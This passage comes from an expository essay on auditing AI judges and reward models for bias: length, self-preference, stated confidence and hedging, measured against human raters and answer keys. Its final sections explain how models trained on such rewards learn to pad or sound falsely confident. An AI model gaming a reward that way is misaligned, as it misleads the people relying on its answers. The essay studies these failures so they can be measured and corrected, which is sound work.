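Random error in the judges' scores could also explain part of it. Suppose a judge scores answers by their quality plus an error with a standard deviation of two points, unrelated to length. When it gives two answers the same score, the longer one is probably better, because longer answers in the example are better on average. A linear version of Bridge would therefore estimate a bias against length of 0.75 points of quality per hundred words, although the judge has none. Bridge has no term for a judge's unexplained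 errors. Its developers warn that a wrongly specified model can distort the estimates and that the coefficients are associations rather than causal effects.

Running the regression in the other direction avoids this problem. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) predicted nine AI judges' scores on 5,364 answers from the average score that three trained raters gave each answer. Longer answers got higher scores from the AI judges, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. In this direction, errors in the human scores would make a judge look biased *towards* length if longer answers are better on average. A result near zero is therefore fairly good evidence that these judges didn't favor length much more than the raters did.

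### Counting how often each side picks the longer answer

When judges compare pairs of answers, researchers often subtract one choice rate from another instead of fitting a model. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve AI judges then saw every pair in both orders. On average, the judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people preferred it 60.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

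| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, relative to people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 |

The difference between a judge's and human raters' choice rates reflects accuracy as well as bias. In the earlier set of a hundred pairs, the longer answer is better in 70, and raters who are right 80% of the time pick the longer answer 62 times. Compared with these raters, a perfect judge appears biased toward length by 8 points, and a judge that flips a coin appears biased against it by 12.

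This probably explains the two negative figures, at least partly. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini were among the three judges that agreed least with people and often failed to give a usable verdict. It doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's 11-point gap, which can't come from unusual accuracy because Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people far more often and had a much smaller gap.

Two further results suggest that length itself, or something close to it, influenced the judges. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was −0.2 points when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, but +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers also had different content, so the judges may have been overvaluing the extra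 material rather than the word count.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, made a similar comparison for spoken conversation. They took the share of pairs in which an evaluator preferred the longer reply and subtracted the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The difference was 12.9 percentage points for people, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that AI judges overvalue length more than people do, but only two of the three had a larger difference than people. The gap between Qwen and people is also small, equivalent to picking the longer reply 58.6% of the time instead of 56.5%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

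If an auditor counted any preference for length as bias, the human listeners would have a bias of 12.9. Qwen's preference for length is 4.4 higher than the listeners', and Gemini's is 8.8 lower. Whether Gemini is biased against long replies depends on whether the listeners were right to prefer them.

### When people are wrong, or disagree

People may over-reward length and polish themselves. If they do, a judge that copies them perfectly has no excess effect by their standard and still gives length too much credit. The arithmetic is simple:

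excess relative to quality = excess relative to people + people's own excess.

Suppose people give a response 2.0 points for a hundred extra words that are worth 1.5. A judge that also gives 2.0 is unbiased relative to people but gives 0.5 too much relative to quality. Correcting it to 1.5 makes it more accurate but reduces its agreement with people.

Maia Polo and colleagues accept that some gaps between people and AI judges may come from human biases. But they argue that if the goal is agreement with people, corrections should be relative to human preferences, because removing the influence of a feature that both value can widen the gap. That seems right for a judge meant to predict what users will like. It doesn't help with a judge meant to find the better medical explanation, because readers' preference for long, confident explanations is part of the problem.

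Choosing the human raters more carefully partly addresses this problem. Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous and may vote after a glance. The annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' study had to check facts where necessary and write a reason for each verdict, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. They could still be wrong, but they are less likely to have picked an answer because it was long.

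Careful people also disagree with each other, so a judge's measured bias depends on whose preferences are used as the standard. The Hindi annotators preferred the longer answer 77% of the time and the English ones 54%. Compared with these preferences, Llama 3.1-70B's preference for length was 10.4 points too strong in English and 9.8 points too weak in Hindi. The English and Hindi answers came mostly from different models, so the annotators may not have differed only in taste. Even so, a single figure for this judge's length bias would average two errors in opposite directions.

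In extreme cases, readers may share almost no preference to compare a judge with. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The readers' agreement was barely above chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. Overall, the reasoning models received 55.2% of the votes. The AI judge scored their stories higher in 98.3% of pairs, and its preference partly tracked sentence length.

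As with the markdown pairs, the gap between 55% and 98% doesn't prove bias by itself, because a judge that predicts the majority should always side with it. But for the 20 pairs written by two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model got only 42.9% of the votes, and the judge still preferred it in 95% of pairs. With so few pairs, it's uncertain which model most readers prefer, so the judge may have agreed with the majority. Even so, readers showed no preference nearly as strong as the judge's.

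Readers who disagree about whole stories can still share a preference about one attribute. The story with the longer sentences tended to get fewer votes (a correlation of −0.59), so on average these readers seem to have preferred shorter sentences. But some readers may have the opposite taste. To account for them, an auditor can measure the judge against each group of readers separately, or accept ties and divided verdicts as the right output.

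### Correct answers and the judge's own work

When a question has a known correct answer, that answer can replace human preference as the standard, and a judge can be right where most people are wrong. Researchers have used this standard most fully to study self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Authorship, the attribute in this case, raises the same difficulty as length, since a strong model may favor its own answers because they are better.

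Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. They calculated two ratios from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer.
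- The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge voted for itself when its own answer was the wrong one.

For Qwen2.5-72B on the mathematics problems, the legitimate ratio was about 97% and the harmful propensity 86%. These figures are compatible because such a strong model is seldom the one that got the problem wrong. If its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, a judge that votes for itself every time has a legitimate ratio of 96%. The ratio therefore reflects the model's skill at mathematics more than its skill at judging. The harmful propensity is more informative, and it tended to be higher in stronger models. Chen and colleagues also found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

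Yet even 86% need not mean that the judge favors its own work. The judge got these problems wrong, so it may be unable to recognize the correct solution no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They left the correct answer in place and measured how much the judge's probability of voting for the wrong answer changed. Both answers are wrong, so the swap should make no difference to a judge that votes only on correctness. Any change is therefore an effect of authorship beyond what correctness explains.

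In their version of the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 34%, an excess of 20 points based on only 20 cases. Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and those of other models slightly more, so it showed no self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining preference was mostly in larger models. Reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference less consistently than Chen and colleagues had found, and some Qwen models favored themselves more when they reasoned first.

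One wrong answer can be worse than another. A judge that treats 12 as the correct answer will also favor any solution that arrives at 12, and its own solution is the most likely to do so. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's own solution, and got similar but less precise results.

The harmful propensity still matters to anyone relying on the verdict, because when a wrong answer wins, the verdict is wrong whatever the cause. But for a leaderboard that includes the judge's own model, the excess is the better measure of favoritism. If every model's mistakes on hard questions fool the judge equally easily, its own model gains no special advantage.

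Many tasks have no answer key, and there Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores again. Leaving out their adjustments for each judge's leniency and for the aspect of quality being scored, the regression is:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error,

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same developer's family wrote it. β takes care of the difference in scale, so γ is the bonus for the judge's own work among answers that people scored equally.

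GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus, and GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families. Llama 3-8B marked itself down, mainly on faithfulness to the prompt. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but some models' scores differed by no more than that.

γ can come out too high if the human raters miss real differences in quality. If a strong model's answers are better than the raters noticed, and the judge did notice, the regression counts the judge's accuracy as favoritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues reran the analysis with scores from other AI judges in place of the human ones and got similar results, which helps, though AI judges may share blind spots. Length can interfere as well. A judge that overvalues long answers and writes short ones could seem free of self-preference because the two biases offset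 each other. Adding length to the regression left the estimates almost unchanged, so this didn't happen here.

Mikhailov and colleagues' human verdicts show that a judge can favor its own answers without favoring those of a related model. Relative to people and to unrelated judges, GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10 points and marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7.

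### The test designer's construct

Exam designers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. They begin with a construct, the ability the test is supposed to measure, and ask what else affects the scores. The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two ways a score can fail. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation caused by something outside the construct, as when a mathematics test with long word problems partly measures reading. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the score leaves out part of what it should measure. Judge 2's two errors roughly match these, since it gives credit for words as such and only half the proper credit for needed points.

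Testers also have a standard check on individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. A difference in average results between the groups isn't enough, because the groups may differ in ability. For an AI judge, the corresponding condition is

E(S | Q = q, L = l) = E(S | Q = q),

so that answers of equal quality get equal scores on average, whatever their length. Judge 1's score can be written as Q + L and Judge 2's as 0.5Q + 0.75L, so at equal quality a hundred extra words add 1 and 0.75 to their scores. Judge 3 passes. The check catches Judge 2, which the total excess effect at face value missed, because comparing answers of equal quality stops its two errors from canceling.

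Testers usually estimate ability from the rest of the same test. If the whole test favors one group, the estimate does too, and the check can miss the bias. An auditor who estimated quality from an AI judge's other scores would have the same problem, so the quality scores have to come from a source other than the judge. They also have to be fairly precise, because random errors in them can make a good judge fail the check, just as errors in the count of needed points did when the auditor compared answers with equal coverage.

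Whether length belongs to the construct is a separate question, which people in essay scoring have argued about for decades. Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page began in the 1960s, predicted teachers' grades from features a computer could count, such as length, which it used as stand-ins for qualities the computer couldn't measure. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, argued that the human graders of the new SAT essay were rewarding length and overlooking factual errors. The usual defense of rewarding length is that students with more to say develop their arguments further, so good essays ought to be longer.

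Both sides would expect length to correlate with grades. If the construct is fluent writing under time pressure, producing a lot of text is part of it. If the construct is the quality of an argument, extra text deserves credit only for the reasons and evidence it adds, and a student coached to fill the page gains marks without arguing any better.

Choosing the construct doesn't settle the question of scale, and AI essay raters can use the same scale very differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. All twelve models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3-70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

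A constant difference in severity drops out of the excess effect when the auditor subtracts one score from another, but a compressed scale still affects it. A judge that scored every answer at half its quality would add 0.75 for a hundred extra words instead of 1.5. At face value, its excess effect would be −0.75, even though it responds only to quality.

Sunkavalli found signs of compression in some sets of essays but not others. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that pattern is an artifact, because the human raters overrated some of the essays they scored very high. A cleaner test used four sets of English essays with two independent human scores per essay. Two sets showed compression, the third showed none, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. No single conversion factor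 would therefore suit every set of essays, so an auditor has to estimate one on the kind of answer the judge will score.

Human-scored samples can be used to correct a judge's scores, within limits. Using 100 Portuguese essays to correct each judge's average severity reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and linear equating reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, reduced it only to 178 because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

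The conversion also goes out of date when the judge model is updated. The average score for the same essays fell by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. A uniform fall would not alter the excess effect of length, but agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five updates that Sunkavalli studied. An auditor should therefore measure the excess effect again after an update, using human-scored answers that include long and short ones at each level of quality.

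## Stated confidence, which should help right answers and hurt wrong ones

Stated confidence should raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. "The capital of Australia is definitely Canberra" helps a reader more than "it might be Canberra", but "definitely Sydney" does more harm than "it might be Sydney". An auditor therefore can't describe the proper effect of confidence with one number, as they can for length in the running example, where a hundred extra words written in the ordinary way are worth 1.5 in any answer. An average over right and wrong answers can hide large errors.

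### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

P(y = 1 | p) = p,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. This is the same idea as calibration of a judge's scores, applied to the writer's claims.

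Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a judge needs something else to score a single one. A scoring rule turns p and y into a number. It is proper if writers get their best expected score by stating the probability they really assign to being right. One proper rule is

score = 1 − (p − y)².

An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when the stated confidence p equals q. The simpler rule 1 − |p − y| isn't proper, because a writer with a 75% chance of being right expects a score of 0.625 for stating 75% confidence and 0.75 for stating 100%.

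The squared rule also gives a higher average score to a model whose stated confidence is lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives a confidence of 75% is calibrated, and it averages 0.81. If it instead gave 95% for half of its answers and 55% for the other half, and was right at those rates, it would average 0.85.

Proper scoring rules differ in how severely they penalize false certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes a family of rewards called Overconfidence-k, under which reporting true confidence still gives the highest expected reward, but overstating confidence reduces that reward less than understating it by the same amount. The quality standard therefore has to specify which rule it uses. Under any strictly proper rule, though, higher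 confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers the score of a wrong one.

The rule scores only the stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets full marks. A complete quality standard would therefore add separate credit for being right. That credit doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't change the effect of confidence.

### A judge that is right on average and wrong every time

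Suppose an editor raises the stated confidence of an answer from 0.6 to 0.9.

| | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.84 | 0.99 | +0.15 |
| Wrong answer | 0.64 | 0.19 | −0.45 |

If 75% of the answers are right, the average change is 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.45, which is zero. We can compare two judges with the rule, one that ignores confidence and one that adds 0.15 to every answer that sounds more confident.

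| Excess effect of raising confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores confidence | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Judge that always adds 0.15 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.15 |

The judge that ignores confidence passes a test on averages even though it gives every answer the wrong amount of credit. It would also pass an invariance test, since its scores don't change with confidence. An auditor who tested only right answers would find no fault with the other judge. The result of the test on averages also depends on how hard the questions are. If only half the answers were right, raising confidence would lower average quality by 0.15, and the judge that ignores confidence would appear biased towards confident answers because its scores wouldn't fall.

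Bias in how a judge treats confidence therefore has to be defined separately for right and wrong answers. An unbiased judge has an excess effect of zero in both groups.

### When the judge can't tell whether the answer is right

A judge without an answer key can at best estimate the probability j that an answer is correct. The expected benefit of raising the stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 is then

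0.15j − 0.45(1 − j) = 0.6j − 0.45.

This is positive only if j is above 75%. If the judge gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, it should mark the confident version down by 0.15. More generally, the judge should prefer the wording whose confidence is closest to its own.

The wording may also be evidence about j. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a judge would otherwise give an answer a 50% chance of being right, these rates lower the chance to 31% when the answer contains a hedge and raise it only to 54% when it doesn't, so the absence of a hedge is very weak evidence of correctness. Overall, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

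An uncertain judge can also look for evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict and flags the answer for human review. The method uses a human-labeled sample to set the uncertainty threshold, aiming to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below a level the user chooses.

Uncertainty also makes auditing harder, because a judge that rewards "definitely Sydney" may be mistaken about geography rather than biased toward confidence. An auditor can first check which answer the judge favors when both use equally confident wording.

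### Early experiments on hedged and assertive wording

Much of this research began with the question of why chatbots rarely admit doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, and 47% of the answers that expressed high certainty were wrong. To find the source of this overconfidence, they used an early reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city named, so any penalty was for the wording alone. Plain openings got an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

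The human preference data behind that reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty. But the comparison doesn't hold content fixed, so the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

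*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did hold the answer fixed. The researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench and attached a line giving a confidence score, a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When they compared two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair, just as the judge that always adds 0.15 would.

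Their remedy shows the reward model each answer with a high and a low confidence score, and trains it to prefer the high score on chosen answers and the low score on rejected ones. After this training, the model did prefer low confidence on rejected answers. But answers can be rejected for reasons other than being wrong. If a correct answer lost because it was rude, training on it would teach the model to prefer low confidence in a correct statement.

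*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents a benchmark called EMBER. In its main test, a judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. GPT-4o inserted common hedges or emphatic phrases into 2,000 answers, and people then checked the edited answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers.

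| Judge | Accepts right answers, plain | Accepts right answers, hedged | Rejects wrong answers, plain | Rejects wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedging made most of the judges more likely to call an answer wrong. They appeared to do better on wrong answers only because they were rejecting hedged answers, and those answers happened to be false. Human judges who saw the same kind of material were about 87% accurate regardless of the wording.

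EMBER counts any influence of wording as bias. That is the right standard for this task, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer it is given. It would be the wrong standard for a judge that scores overall quality, which should give a wrong answer more credit when it is hedged. The human comparison is limited in the same way, because people who can ignore a hedge when checking an answer against a key may still care about it when choosing which answer to rely on.

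### What has changed with newer judges

Assertive wording now seldom persuades a strong judge to choose the worse answer. In the benchmark by Hongli Zhou and colleagues, which treats assertiveness as irrelevant to quality, a language model rewrote each pair of answers to make the better one more tentative and the worse one more assertive. The edits reversed 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts and 68.4% of those of Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging. They reversed 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

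Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more recent models on 500 pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right ones with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a warning about confident wording to the prompt raised Gemma and gpt-oss to about 96%. Invented citations misled the models much more than confident wording did. When the wrong answers included them, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma, which is close to guessing.

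These are good results for anyone who needs judges to pick the right answer, but they don't show that the judges treat confidence properly. Suppose the stated confidence of the right answer in a pair falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and that of the wrong answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the squared rule, the right answer's lead grows from 0.35 to 0.65, so the verdict should become easier. A judge that ignores confidence would never reverse a verdict in such a test, so it would get a perfect result. To detect its error, an auditor has to compare two wordings of the same wrong answer.

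Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, made that comparison for five reward models. They define a model as unbiased if, on questions it can handle, it ranks a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. If direct answers express 0.9 confidence and hedged ones 0.6, the squared rule gives the same order, with scores of 0.99, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.19. If the hedge meant less than 50% confidence, the two middle answers would swap places unless the standard gave extra credit for being right.

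The direct answers had the form "The answer is X", and the hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | How often it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the early OpenAssistant model) | 27–39% | 9.4 |
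| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

The percentages in the middle column should be close to 100. Instead, the models nearly always preferred the direct version, and three of the four newer ones did so more consistently than the old one. But the Skywork-Llama model is among the most robust in Hongli Zhou's benchmark, where assertive wording reversed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts. The contrast may be partly because Fein and colleagues used answers without reasoning, so the wording was a large part of what the reward model could judge.

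Failure to identify the right answer doesn't explain the preference for direct wording. When Skywork-Llama had ranked a wrong option above the right answer, it should have preferred the hedged version of the right answer, since its ranking implied that answer was false. It preferred the direct version in 87–100% of these cases. AllenAI's model did reverse its preference as it should on one set of questions. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the right answer first, and 23.5% of the time when it hadn't.

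Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct wording, and removed it before the model computed its reward. Skywork-Llama's preference for the direct version of a right answer fell to 59–74% where it had ranked the answer correctly and to 23–51% where it hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. So the original preference seems to have been largely a fixed bonus for directness, which hid a weaker, more sensible response to whether the answer was right. Reducing such a bonus is useful even to developers mainly worried about length, because Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty in training can raise stated confidence.

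### Whether readers simply want clear answers

A defender of these reward models could reply that directness is good style, because readers have to act on what they read and a heavily qualified answer is tiring and hard to use. If so, assertive wording deserves some credit whether or not the answer is right, and a fixed bonus for it is partly justified.

People respond well to confident advisors. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisors who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was a confident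 advisor who added "probably". In all but one of the studies in Gaertig and Simmons's later work (2023), participants were generally more likely to follow a forecast that came with a confidence interval.

These results suggest that readers value clear wording and can get it without false certainty. "Canberra, and I'm about 60% sure" is as clear as "definitely Canberra". Suppose clear wording is worth 0.2 to the reader. Making a vague answer clear while keeping its stated confidence at 0.6 is then worth +0.2, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the stated confidence also rises to 0.9, the change is worth +0.35 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. A judge may give the 0.2 to every clear answer, but the rest of its response to confidence still has to depend on correctness.

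An auditor can separate the effect of wording from the effect of stated confidence by writing four versions of each answer, with vague or clear wording and a stated confidence of 60% or 90%. The difference in the judge's scores between vague and clear versions at the same percentage measures the effect of wording. The difference between the 60% and 90% versions, when both are equally clear, measures the effect of stated confidence. The auditor can then compare this second effect with the scoring rule, separately for right and wrong answers.

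People treat an answer that doesn't mention confidence as confident, not neutral. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues showed people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's". A reward model that prefers plain statements is therefore rewarding implied high confidence as well as brevity.

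In another experiment, participants earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. One group saw wording that matched the AI's accuracy and made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group, which saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20, made the right choice 76% of the time during those 20 and 86% afterwards, even though the wording was accurate from then on. A third group saw five hedged right answers among the first 20 and recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result supports punishing false certainty more heavily than needless doubt.

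Readers' ratings are a poor guide to how much a judge should reward assertiveness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' ratings with expert annotations and found that the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. A judge that copies such ratings will reward assertiveness partly because it hides errors. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong.

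Some hedges are polite phrasing rather than claims about probability. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models as evaluators of job candidates, using hedged and confident versions of answers with the same technical content. Llama 70B described five confident answers as showing exceptional competency or deep understanding, but didn't rate any hedged answer as showing clear understanding. If "I think" is only a candidate's manner of speaking, the hedge shouldn't affect the score, and a biased score wrongs the candidate. An auditor therefore has to decide what a hedge means to its reader before applying the scoring rule.

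## What happens when a model is trained against a corrected judge

A judge can reasonably use length as evidence of quality when it scores a fixed set of answers. But if developers use its scores as a reward to train a model, the model learns to write longer answers, and the longer answers may no longer be better. Whether a judge is biased when it uses an attribute therefore depends partly on how people use the scores.

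### Evidence that weakens under training

The judge with an unreliable count of needed points, C′, scores existing answers most accurately with C′ + 0.5L, because length, L, helps predict the points that the count misses.

Now suppose a developer trains a model on these scores with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

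(its probability under the starting model) × exp(S / β),

where S is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If all the variables are normally distributed, training changes the average of any feature F by

Cov(F, S) / β,

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. A bonus for length therefore improves coverage only if that model's longer answers cover more points.

The table compares two starting models. The first adds points at the usual rate when it writes more. The second pads, so its length and coverage are unrelated, but its answers otherwise vary as much as the first model's answers of a given length. The second reward, C′ − L, is the score minus the average score at that length. Training moves each model a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.02 from its starting point.

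| Starting model | Reward | Change in length | Change in needed points | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds points | C′ + 0.5L | +15 words | +0.24 | +0.41 |
| Adds points | C′ − L | 0 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Pads | C′ + 0.5L | +7 words | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Pads | C′ − L | −12 words | +0.12 | +0.29 |

The correction makes training less effective for a model that lengthens its answers with useful content and more effective for one that pads them. An audit on a fixed set of answers gives the same figures in both cases, because the judge, the correction and the audited answers are the same. A model may also switch from adding useful content to padding during training, since it can always pad an answer after it runs out of useful things to add.

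### Subtracting reliance on an attribute

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a developer removes one bias from a reward model and then trains a model on the corrected scores. They define reliance by regressing the scores on a list of features over the audit distribution:

S = g₁F₁ + g₂F₂ + … + remainder.

The reward model's reliance on length is g, the coefficient for length in a regression of the model's scores. The standard correction subtracts g × length from every score. Repeating the regression on the same data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This follows from the algebra whether or not the correction improved the reward, so a zero coefficient is not evidence of improvement.

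The coefficient also depends on which variables the list includes. For the score C′ + 0.5L, with every variable measured from its average, a list containing only length gives a coefficient of 1.5 and a corrected score of C′ − L. This correction removes everything that correlates with length. If the list also includes the judge's count, the coefficient is 0.5 and the corrected score is C′, so the correction removes only the credit for length at a given count.

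Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. The comparison covers average true reward (quality by the chosen standard) and the other spurious features (those that do not themselves affect true reward).

| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
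|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Bias substitution is a correction that shifts training pressure from one attribute to another without improving true reward. The mechanism follows from the covariance formula. If a model's long answers contain most of its hedging, a penalty on length also selects against hedging, and the model sounds more confident even though nobody changed the reward for confidence.

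The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would count as a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome both changes.

### What an audit can't establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection using only scores computed on the audit distribution. The result holds for accuracy on preference pairs, correlation with length and any combination of such measures, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer.

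The proof constructs four starting models and keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data the same. Call the three features length, confidence and real quality. The original reward gives equal credit to each, true reward depends only on real quality, and the correction removes the credit for length. The models differ only in how these features go together in their own answers:

| Real quality of the model's longer answers | Length and confidence | Outcome of the correction |
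|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unrelated | Success |
| Lower | Related | Contaminated success |
| Slightly higher | Related | Harmful substitution |
| Higher | Unrelated | Overcorrection |

The result shows that audit scores can't guarantee an outcome, but they may still help predict one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

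The proof also requires that the audited answers come from a different distribution than the starting model's answers. If the starting model wrote the audited answers and the auditor knows β, the auditor can estimate what training would do by weighting each answer by exp(S / β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

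A companion theorem shows that an auditor can classify the outcome correctly from the changes in average true reward and in the average of every other spurious feature between the two trained models' own answers. The theorem assumes that training reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, that scores and features are bounded, and that no listed feature duplicates the others. The auditor also has to know the true reward and which features are spurious.

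This second result follows almost directly from the definitions, since those two kinds of change define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is measuring true reward. Averages can also hide important changes, such as stated confidence rising on wrong answers and falling on right ones.

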